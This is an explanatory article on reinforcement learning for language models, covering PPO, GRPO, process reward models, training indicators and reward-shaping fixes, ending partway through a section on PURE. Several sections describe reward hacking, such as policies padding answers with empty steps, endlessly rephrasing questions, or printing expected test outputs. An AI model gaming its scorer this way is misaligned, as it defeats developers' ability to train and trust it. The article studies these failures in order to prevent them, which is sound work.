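# Process Rewards and Training Indicators as Stabilisers of Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

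## How a language model is trained by reinforcement, and what can be measured on the way

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, something rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make well-rated actions more likely. For a language model, each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of one), and the rating usually comes only after the whole answer. A program may check the final number against the known solution, a test suite may run the code, or a second model trained on human preferences may grade the reply. Developers apply reinforcement learning after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and to imitate example answers. OpenAI used it at scale in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and it has since become a standard way to improve models at mathematics and programming.

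During reinforcement learning, a model's performance may fall suddenly, or its score may keep rising while its answers get worse. Engineers can use two kinds of extra feedback to counter these problems. A *process reward* scores part of an answer, such as a reasoning step, one turn of work with a tool, or a single token. An *optimisation indicator* is a number that describes the training run itself, such as how varied the model's output still is or how far the model has moved from its starting point.

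### The training loop

Researchers call the model under training the *policy*, since it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and they call one complete sampled answer a *rollout*. One turn of the loop runs as follows:

1. The training software draws a batch of prompts, for instance mathematics problems with known answers.
2. The policy writes several rollouts for each prompt. It samples tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the rollouts differ.
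3. A scorer gives each rollout a reward.
4. The algorithm converts rewards into *advantages*, which express how much better or worse a rollout did than some baseline.
5. The optimiser changes the model's parameters. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable, within limits on how far the policy may move.
6. The updated policy writes the next batch.

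*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) formulates reinforcement learning for language models in the usual way. The state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token fully determines the next state, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The reward is typically zero at every step except the last.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on about 144,000 questions, with 64 rollouts per question, each capped at 1,024 tokens. The model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

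The basic update for a token is its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. That works for one step on fresh rollouts. Rollouts are expensive, though, and it is tempting to take several steps on the same batch, by which time the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the text. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that this often leads to destructively large updates. Their method, PPO, tracks the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy sampled it:

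$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\text{probability of token }t\text{ under the current policy}}{\text{probability of token }t\text{ at sampling time}}$$

and maximises

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $A_t$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, often 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.10 at sampling time. With a positive advantage, the objective rewards raising that probability to 0.12 and nothing further. With a negative advantage, it rewards lowering it to 0.08 and nothing further. The minimum makes the limit one-sided: if an update has pushed a token the wrong way, the full gradient stays in force to bring it back. Clipping removes the incentive to leave the band. It does not fence the policy in, because updates for other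 tokens act on the same parameters.

The original evidence for clipping comes from seven simulated robots and very small networks. Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39, because on one robot it ended far below the random policy.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) points out that many language-model runs take a single gradient step per batch, so the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. DeepSeekMath also used a single update per batch. By contrast, DAPO, a recipe for training reasoning models, takes 16 steps per batch. The open Tülu 3 models used four steps at 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one at 405 billion to keep training stable.

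A different restraint still works in single-step runs, namely a penalty on distance from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The distance is the KL divergence. To estimate it, the software takes the tokens that the policy wrote and averages the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference does. In the usual version of PPO for language models, the penalty comes off the reward at each token:

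$$r_t = r_\varphi(q,o_{\le t})-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $r_\varphi$ is the scorer's reward for output $o$ on question $q$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Clipping compares the policy only with its version from one batch earlier, so the policy can stay within the clipping range at every batch and still drift far over a thousand batches. The penalty compares the policy with the model it started from.

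Many recent projects have nevertheless dropped the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to use tools on mathematics problems, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which starts with mathematics and then broadens to other domains, both omit it to encourage exploration. Lambert describes the same trend across reasoning work. Engineers can still log the divergence in such runs, but no penalty limits its growth.

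### One group of four rollouts

An advantage needs a baseline. PPO gets one from a *value model*, a second network that predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. This network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well when only the last token carries a reward. DeepSeekMath introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without it and uses the average of the group as the baseline. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$:

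$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R_i$ is the rollout's reward, $\bar R$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some code, including the example in Lambert's book, uses the sample standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5. Only the scale differs.)

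More generally, if a fraction $p$ of the group is right, a right answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. One success among 64 rollouts therefore gets about 7.9, while each of the 63 failures gets −0.13. Rare failures on easy problems likewise get large negative advantages. Lambert treats this as a bias, caused by dividing by the standard deviation, towards questions where nearly all answers agree. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips this division, would give advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 in the example, but it gets a weaker signal from problems that the policy almost never solves.

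If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. All four advantages are then zero, and the rewards give no gradient. If the loss contains a KL term, the group's only effect is to pull the policy back towards the reference.

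This happens often. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail every attempt in about 81% of groups of four, but in only about 4% of groups of 64. One remedy is therefore to use large groups. Another, which *Reasoning Curriculum* takes from DAPO, is to keep only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

Step-level feedback addresses a different problem with the formula, which is that the advantage $\hat A_i$ has no token index, so every token in a rollout gets the same value. In the winning rollout, that value is 1.73, even for tokens in a false start that the policy later corrected or a wrong step whose error happened to cancel out. A rollout with nine sound steps and an arithmetic slip in the tenth gets −0.58 throughout if it loses. Over many rollouts the noise partly averages out, since good steps appear more often in winning answers. This is slow for long answers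 because the reward provides only one bit of information about thousands of tokens.

Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each rollout, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalised a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Lambert lists overthinking as a possible result of this kind of length bias.

### Scores for steps and readings from the run

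Process rewards address the missing index directly. DeepSeekMath describes a version of GRPO that uses them. A trained model, called a process reward model (PRM), scores each step of each rollout. The algorithm normalises each score by subtracting the mean of all step scores in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If the three steps of a wrong answer have normalised scores of 0.6, 0.4 and −1.5, their tokens get advantages of −0.5, −1.1 and −1.5. The bad step is penalised most, but the two sound steps before it also lose probability. A rule for dividing reward among tokens is called a *credit assignment* rule, and the choice of rule matters as much as the quality of the scores.

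Optimisation indicators carry no information about which step was wrong. They describe the state of the policy, or of the machinery that trains it.

| Indicator | What it measures | A worrying reading |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How spread out the next-token probabilities are | Near zero, so that rollouts are almost copies; or a steep climb towards random text |
| KL divergence | How far the policy has moved from the reference model | A sudden jump, or growth without better results |
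| Reward spread | Standard deviation of rewards within a group | Zero in most groups, so that rewards teach nothing |
| Gradient norm | Size of the parameter change that a batch calls for | Spikes |
| Length | Mean number of tokens per rollout | Growth without better answers, or a sudden drop |
| Truncation rate | Share of rollouts that reach the length cap unfinished | A steady rise |
| Sampler-trainer gap | Difference between the probabilities that the generation software and the training software give to the same tokens | Growth over the run |

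Entropy at one position is $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th possible next token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. Low entropy can also reduce the spread of rewards, because a policy that writes the same answer four times earns the same reward each time.

Truncation can corrupt the reward as well as waste computing time. A learned scorer trained only on finished answers gives unpredictable scores to unfinished ones. Lambert advises scoring only answers that end properly and giving the rest a fixed penalty.

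Large projects generate text with one program, the sampler, and compute gradients with another, the trainer. The two differ in numerical precision and in how they divide up the arithmetic, so identical parameters can give slightly different probabilities. This difference is the sampler-trainer gap. An algorithm that treats the two sets of probabilities as equal is training on text from a policy other than the one it is updating, even before the first gradient step.

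### Three places where a signal can enter

A step score or an indicator affects training only if someone connects it to the training process. It can be part of the reward, change the weight of an update, or be the input to a rule that stops or adjusts the run. Researchers have used KL divergence in all three ways.

PPO for language models puts the divergence in the reward, as in the formula above. GRPO instead adds it to the loss as a separate term (DeepSeekMath used a coefficient of 0.04), which keeps the advantage calculation simple. Other signals scale how much each token contributes to the update. Dividing by the spread of the rewards does this, and discarding a group whose rewards are all equal is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero.

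Schulman and colleagues had already tested a rule that adjusts the penalty coefficient $\beta$ throughout the run, as an alternative to clipping. After each update, their software measured the divergence between the new policy and the previous one. It halved $\beta$ if the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubled $\beta$ if the divergence was more than 1.5 times the target. The best setting of this rule scored 0.74 on the simulated robots, compared with 0.72 for the best fixed coefficient and 0.82 for clipping. Early code for language models had similar controllers, which usually aimed for a chosen distance from the reference model. According to Lambert, most current code keeps the coefficient fixed.

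Training pushes the policy to increase any measurement included in the reward, so the policy can earn more reward by exploiting flaws in that measurement. A measurement used only in a stopping rule creates no such pressure, but it also provides no training signal and can at most end a bad run early.

### What can go wrong

Descriptions of failed runs use "collapse", "overfitting" and "hacking" loosely. The failures are different, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

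*Divergence* means updates become so large or erratic that training stops improving the policy. *Collapse* is a sharp fall in true performance from which the run does not recover unaided. It can leave a policy worse than random, as it did with the unrestrained robot. For language models, Lambert suggests watching benchmarks that this stage of training normally barely changes, such as MMLU, which tests general knowledge. Their scores can drop by 10 to 20 points when something in the set-up is badly broken.

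An overfitting run can look healthy because the training reward keeps rising. The policy may fit the *training problems*, improving on them but not on new ones. It may also fit an *imperfect scorer*, learning to write whatever a reward model overrates. In an experiment Lambert recounts, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preferences in half, trained a scorer on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the scorers. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that scorer no longer carried over to the other. Finally, the policy may fit a *shortcut* that passes a correctly working check without doing the task, such as writing code that simply prints the outputs the tests expect. The last two cases are both *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward in ways that do not serve the task.

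*Pathological behaviour* refers to visible faults in the text. Lambert mentions repeated text, switches of language, large numbers of special characters, and mathematics that reads well but arrives at a wildly wrong answer. Padding and empty answers also count. The symptom alone does not identify the cause. If padding grows while the reward rises, the scorer is probably rewarding it. If repetition spreads while the reward falls, the policy is probably damaged, and a better scorer would not help.

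### Where step labels come from

Step-level feedback for language models started with school mathematics. Uesato and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps for grade-school word problems. The two gave similar rates of wrong final answers, but feedback on steps, or a learned scorer that imitated it, reduced faulty reasoning behind correct answers. Lightman and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, extended this work to harder problems on a much larger scale. They paid people to mark individual steps as correct, neutral or incorrect and released about 800,000 of these labels as PRM800K.

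A PRM trained on such labels reads the problem and the steps so far, and gives its score at the end of each step, often at a line break. With labels $y_i$ of 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, its training minimises the ordinary classification loss summed over the $K$ steps:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[y_i\log r_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\big]$$

where $r_i$ is the predicted probability that step $i$ is valid.

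Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd (2023) replaced them with sampling. To label step three of a solution, for example, it cuts the solution off after that step, has a model finish it eight times, and counts how many continuations reach the known answer. If six do, step three gets a label of 0.75, or 1 under a rule that requires only one success. If no continuation from step four succeeds, step four is probably where the solution went wrong. Labelling a ten-step solution this way takes eighty extra generations.

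The two methods also measure different things. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates labels for *correctness* from labels for *value*, meaning the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point. A step can be correct but add no value, and a wrong step keeps a high value if the model usually repairs it. Sampled labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations, since a weak model can fail even from a good position. Yang and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that sampled labels are often worse than human ones.

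These early works mainly showed gains in selection, where a fixed model writes many solutions, the PRM scores them all, and the best-scoring one becomes the answer. Lightman and colleagues tested their scorer this way and did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions. Training requires a much more robust scorer. An error in the PRM harms selection only if one of the candidates happens to trigger it, but in training every update moves the policy towards whatever the PRM overrates, so the policy produces more and more of the text on which the PRM is wrong. Liu and colleagues find that published comparisons are consistent with this. PRMs are often better than outcome scorers for selection and search when reliable step scores are available, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, because plain outcome rewards can do better and PRMs may suffer severe reward hacking.

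## Step scores added to PPO on mathematics problems

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of step scores as a training reward in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained the same small model with PPO several times and changed only the reward. The paper is from October 2024 and its largest models have 7 billion parameters, so its accuracies are no guide to current systems. Its finding that policies learn to pad their answers with steps is still relevant, because the same happens when language models do the judging.

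Most of the comparisons use Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Each training batch held 1,024 mathematics questions with eight rollouts per question, and the models were tested on MATH. The PRM started from the same model and was trained on automatic labels in the style of Math-Shepherd. Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote eight continuations from each step, and the step was labelled correct if at least one of them reached the right answer.

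The total reward for an answer with $K$ steps was

$$R=\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k + c\cdot\text{Correct}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $r_k$ is the PRM's score for the answer up to and including step $k$, a number between 0 and 1, and Correct is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. Gao and colleagues set $\alpha=1$, $c=5$ and $\beta=0.1$.

### Why empty steps paid

Every $r_k$ is positive, so every extra step raises the sum. Six steps with scores of 0.9 add 5.4, more than the 5 for a correct answer, even if they contribute nothing to the solution. The labelling rule also counts an empty line such as "Step done" as a correct step when it follows a sound partial solution, because the larger model can still finish the solution from there. Training on these labels therefore does little to teach the PRM to give empty lines low scores.

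The policy quickly learned to raise its reward by adding steps. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the task is to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The policy opens with bare headings ("Understand pattern", "Find known numbers"), which the PRM scores at 0.98 and 0.97, and then writes steps of a single word or symbol. These score only 0.12 to 0.20, but they still add to the total, which reaches 146.42. Without step scores, a correct answer would have earned 5.

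Two obvious remedies, subtracting a fixed penalty per step and dividing the scores by the number of steps, did not work. Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions by hand with nonsense steps or repeated sentences, and under each remedy some of the padded versions still received higher returns than the originals.

The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set in per cent. "Greedy" means the model always takes its most probable token, and "sampled" means it draws tokens at random, as it does for rollouts.

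| Reward used in training | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success reward alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success + learned scorer for the whole answer | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Success + raw step scores, after epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Success + normalised step scores, after epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Success + normalised step scores, after epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
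| Success + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Success + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Success + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

One pass through the training questions with raw step scores cut the model's greedy accuracy by more than half. The scorer for whole answers neither helped nor hurt, presumably because it only estimates what the answer check already establishes.

The normalised run is the more instructive failure because normalisation would have seemed to work if the experiment had ended after epoch 2. The run used the kind of normalisation that DeepSeekMath applied to step scores, and after two epochs it looked almost as good as the run with the success reward. Its greedy accuracy dropped sharply from the third epoch on.

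### Clip and Delta

Both of the fixes that worked put a ceiling on what step scores can add to an answer. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and discards anything above zero:

$$r_k^{\text{Clip}}=\min(r_k-\eta,\ 0)$$

A step above the threshold gets nothing and a step below it gets a penalty, so the policy cannot gain by adding steps. *Delta* replaces each score with its difference from the next one and ignores the last step, which the success reward already covers:

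$$r_k^{\text{Delta}}=\begin{cases}r_k-r_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ r_k & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K\end{cases}$$

If an answer's four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the raw sum is 3.0. Clip with a threshold of 0.8 gives 0, 0, −0.4 and 0, a total of −0.4. Delta gives 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0, a total of 0.9. Adding ten filler steps at the end, each with a score of 0.9, raises the raw sum to 12.0 but doesn't change the Clip or Delta totals. Under Clip, each filler step contributes zero. Under Delta, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the first step's score.

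The combined version applies Clip and then takes differences. It had the best greedy accuracy, 31.44%, and removed a loss of roughly 20 points. Its gain over the success reward alone is only 0.86 points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems. The standard error of each accuracy is about 0.65 points, and Gao and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. The gain at 1.5 billion parameters would therefore be weak evidence on its own.

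The comparison was repeated on five more Qwen models, which strengthens the evidence. Adding step scores to the success reward raised greedy accuracy on MATH in five of the six cases, by 0.22 to 0.86 points, but lowered it on Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, from 76.42 to 76.00. Sampled accuracy rose in all six, by 0.41 to 1.84 points. The benefit is probably real, but it is small compared with what the success reward achieves by itself on the weaker models. PURE, a later method, uses the lowest step score instead of the sum.

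### Shaping rewards with a potential

A bonus meant to help an agent learn can change the goal, a risk known long before language models. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a bonus for riding towards a target and no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a row of positions in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name by Ng, Harada and Russell. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

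Ng, Harada and Russell's solution gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and makes the bonus for a move from $s$ to $s'$ a difference of potentials:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards when it is below 1. In the row of positions, a move back now forfeits the 3 that the move forward earned, and a round trip costs 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus. Their theorem states that adding $F$ to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The proof rests on a telescoping sum, in which each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

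$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the term for the final state vanishes, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every policy that starts in $s_0$. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies also keep their ranking, because this shift applies equally to every policy.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the conditions. The potential must depend only on the state and stay fixed during training. It may change if the shaping reward subtracts the old potential of the state the policy leaves and adds the new potential of the state it enters. In tasks without an end, the potential must be bounded and $\gamma$ must be below 1. In tasks that end, the usual rule is that every final state has zero potential. This last rule is easy to break by accident with language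 models. If a finished answer keeps its PRM score as its potential, the sum of the shaping rewards includes that score, and the policy again earns more for final text that the scorer overrates.

Conversely, according to Bahrpeyma, no other bonus that depends only on the transition preserves the optimal policies in every environment, apart from a simple rescaling of the reward. A designer who wants another form needs to know more about the task.

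### Why Delta is not potential-based shaping

Delta resembles the potential-based shaping covered by the theorem because both subtract neighbouring scores, but they differ in when a step gets its reward. Suppose the potential of a partial answer is its PRM score, the potential of the bare question is zero, and $\gamma=1$. Potential-based shaping then gives step $k$ the score after that step minus the score before it, while Delta subtracts the score after the next step instead.

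PPO credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. For the four-step answer above, leaving out the success reward, these returns are:

| Step | PRM score | Return under Delta | Return under potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 |

Under potential-based shaping, the return from step 3 is minus the score after step 2. That score was fixed before the policy chose step 3, so a higher-scoring third step would not change the return. Under Delta, the return from step 3 is the score of step 3. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that, under Delta, the return from each step except the last is that step's score plus the success reward.

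Training with Delta therefore still pushes the policy towards steps that the scorer rates highly. Suppose one opening scores 0.9 and leads to a right answer half the time, while another scores 0.3 and leads to one 60% of the time. With a success reward of 5, the expected returns are 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4 and 0.3 + 3.0 = 3.3, so training favours the first opening even though it succeeds less often. No score exceeds 1, so the error is bounded, and this bound stopped the runaway padding.

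Delta alone also leaves a slight incentive to put off ending the answer, a smaller flaw, because the last step gets a score of zero. A step that ends the answer gets only the success reward, whereas the same step followed by another also gets its own score. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, because no score is then above zero. This may partly explain why the combination did best, although the experiment cannot distinguish its lead from noise.

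Potential-based shaping can speed up learning only where the algorithm relies on value estimates that are still poor, as PPO often does. Shaping shifts the return of every possible next step by the same amount, and subtracting a baseline cancels this shift, so if the algorithm uses complete returns, the expected update is the same as without shaping. With GRPO's single score per rollout, the shaping term is identical for all answers to a question and cancels out. Researchers still build on the method. *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, derives a potential from distances between a language model's internal states and uses it to reward the intermediate steps of agents.

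### Keeping right answers on top

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2026), presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, extends the idea to language models trained on a sparse verifiable reward and a dense, error-prone one. It adapts two existing methods. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts the mean step score of an answer from each of its steps. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.75, so the steps get 0.15, 0.15, −0.35 and 0.05. These adjusted scores sum to zero for an answer of any length, so the total reward equals the verifiable reward.

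The other method, ADOPS, comes from *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). It changes step scores only when they could put a wrong answer above a right one. Let $U^*$ be the highest total of step scores obtained from a given point, or zero if that total is negative. If the answer is wrong, ADOPS lowers the step reward where necessary to keep the return just under $1+U^*$. If the answer is right, ADOPS raises the step reward where necessary so that the scores total at least $U^*$, and the success reward adds 1, which keeps the return above that of a wrong answer.

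Forbes and colleagues tested both methods on VersaPRM, a collection of about 84,000 answers to 5,750 questions in which every line of reasoning is labelled 1 (good) or −1 (poor). For each question, they identified the answer with the highest total reward. When the labels were simply added to the success reward, 44.8% of all answers in the collection were correct answers without the highest reward for their question, and 3.2% were wrong answers with the highest reward. Delta reduced the first figure to 0.6% but raised the second to 13.5%. GRM and ADOPS reduced both to zero.

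With a success reward of 1, a right answer with a good first line totals 2 under Delta, while a wrong answer totals at most 1. A wrong answer can therefore score highest only if the collection contains no right answer with a good first line for that question. This is still a flaw, since training would reinforce wrong answers on the hardest questions, but the 13.5% does not mean that Delta generally ranks wrong answers above right ones. The figure for GRM is necessarily zero because the step scores cancel out of every total.

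The larger limitation is that Forbes and colleagues re-scored existing answers instead of training a model. Their three-page abstract shows which answers would have the highest return. It does not show whether PPO, which credits steps separately, would learn faster with GRM or ADOPS than with the success reward alone, or even whether it would avoid padding.

A cruder way to keep right answers scored above wrong ones is to add a bonus only to answers that pass the check. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) uses this method and proves that, apart from penalties for bad formatting, every right answer gets at least the base reward and no wrong answer gets more than zero. However, sound steps in a failed answer get no credit, and rewarding such steps was a main reason for using process rewards.

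### Rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) changes what the PRM's score measures, whereas the methods so far keep the scores and try to limit the damage they cause. It rewards a step for *progress*, the change the step makes to the chance of a correct final answer. A step that raises that chance from 30% to 50% gets 0.2. A step that restates the question doesn't change the chance, so it gets nothing.

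The chance of success depends on who finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues use a separate model, which they call the *prover*, written $\mu$. Each step $a$ in state $s$ then has the effective reward

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $Q^{\pi}$ is the policy's own chance of success after the step and $A^{\mu}$ is the step's progress under the prover.

The prover has to differ from the policy, because a standard policy gradient already reinforces steps that improve the policy's own chance of success, and adding the same quantity again leaves the direction of the update unchanged. The prover must also be neither too weak nor too strong. If it fails or succeeds regardless of which step it continues from, progress is close to zero at every step.

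The effect can be calculated for a *best-of-K* prover, which makes $K$ attempts and keeps a correct one if there is any, so a success rate of $Q$ becomes $1-(1-Q)^K$. Suppose a step raises the policy's success rate from 10% to 30%, a gap of 20 percentage points. With four attempts, the prover's rate rises from 34% to 76%, a gap of 42 points. With 32 attempts, it rises from 97% to nearly 100%, a gap of about 3 points. When Setlur and colleagues used such provers to guide a search over solutions, four attempts worked better than either two or 32.

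They also report using a strong prover's absolute success rate as the reward, instead of the change in that rate. The policy learned to rephrase the question repeatedly and never solved it. A strong prover still succeeds from a rephrased question, so the step scores highly even though it makes no progress. The mechanism resembles the one behind the padding in Gao's runs, although the scorer and the models were different.

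Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, then trained them with reinforcement learning. Adding progress rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7 points over outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies. Progress rewards also preserved more variety in the smaller policy. With 64 or more attempts at a problem, it solved more problems than the model before reinforcement learning, while the policy trained on outcome rewards alone solved fewer.

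These gains are far larger than Gao's 0.86 points, but the two experiments differ in models, algorithms and reward weights, so comparing them does not isolate the benefit of measuring progress. The sixfold saving also excludes the computation needed to produce the labels. For each policy, Setlur and colleagues collected more than 300,000 partial solutions and estimated each one's chance of success from 20 continuations, which required about 6 million generations before training began.

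Progress rewards also lack the 1999 guarantee, even though they are differences of a potential. If each step received credit for its own progress and all later progress, the sum would telescope to the final outcome minus the prover's chance before the step, and only the outcome would affect the choice of step. Setlur and colleagues credit each step with its own progress alone, so the extra signal does not cancel out, but it can pull the policy away from the most successful answer if the prover misjudges a step. Their weights, 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger, make this pull considerable. Setlur and colleagues require that the prover not disagree too much with the policy about which steps are good, but they leave open how to pick a suitable prover as the policy changes during training. In their runs, the policy soon became stronger than the fixed prover, yet the gains continued.

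## PURE: crediting the worst step instead of the sum

When researchers use a PRM to pick the best of many finished solutions, they usually rank the solutions by their lowest step score, because one wrong step is enough to spoil an answer. Reinforcement learning adds the step scores up instead. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) argue that this mismatch is the main reason policies hack PRMs. Their method, PURE, trains the policy to raise its lowest step score.

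### How the minimum replaces the sum

Suppose an answer has $n$ steps with scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$, and step $w$ has the lowest score. PURE gives step $t$ the return

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one therefore gets the worst score, since the earlier steps led to the mistake. Later steps get nothing because they do not affect the minimum.

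Take a wrong solution whose four steps score 0.6, 0.4, −0.5 and 0.3. (The PRM in PURE gives negative scores to steps that it rates as wrong.) Without discounting, and before subtracting a baseline, the returns are:

| Step | PRM score | Return under the sum | Return under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

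Under the sum, training makes the faulty step less probable and the other three more probable, even though the solution is wrong. The policy can then get more reward by writing more openings like the first two steps and avoiding the calculations where errors happen. Under the minimum, training makes the first three steps less probable and neither encourages nor discourages the fourth.

This is less precise than the step scores would allow. Steps 1 and 2 are sound, yet they get the same penalty as the mistake, as they would with an outcome reward. The PRM contributes a graded score for the whole answer without needing a known solution, and the steps after the worst one receive no penalty.

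Under PURE, as under Clip and Delta, padding a response with extra steps no longer increases its return. Extra steps cannot raise the minimum step reward. But removing a step cannot lower the minimum either, so PURE replaces the incentive to write more steps with a weaker one to write fewer.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues keep the sum and change the scores that go into it:

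$$r_i^{*}=\frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(-r_j/T)}\;r_i$$

The fraction is a weight that grows as the score falls, and the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. At $T=0.1$, the value PURE used, the third step in the example gets a weight of 0.9995, and the transformed scores add up to the minimum-based returns to within 0.001. At $T=1$, the returns would be about −0.001, −0.09, −0.17 and 0.06, so the first step would receive almost no penalty. In a short comparison on one model, the average test score was 45.6 at a temperature of 0.1 and 42.8 at both 0.01 and 1.

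### Three rewards, three models

Cheng and colleagues built their PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained it on the human labels in PRM800K. It was strong for its time. Using it to choose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem gave 62.6% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote.

They then trained three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) on about 8,000 MATH problems of medium and high difficulty, with eight rollouts per problem. Each model had three separate runs: one used only step scores, one used only a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct final answer, and one used step scores on every problem plus the verifiable reward on a random tenth of them. The baseline for an answer's verifiable reward was the average reward of the other answers in its group.

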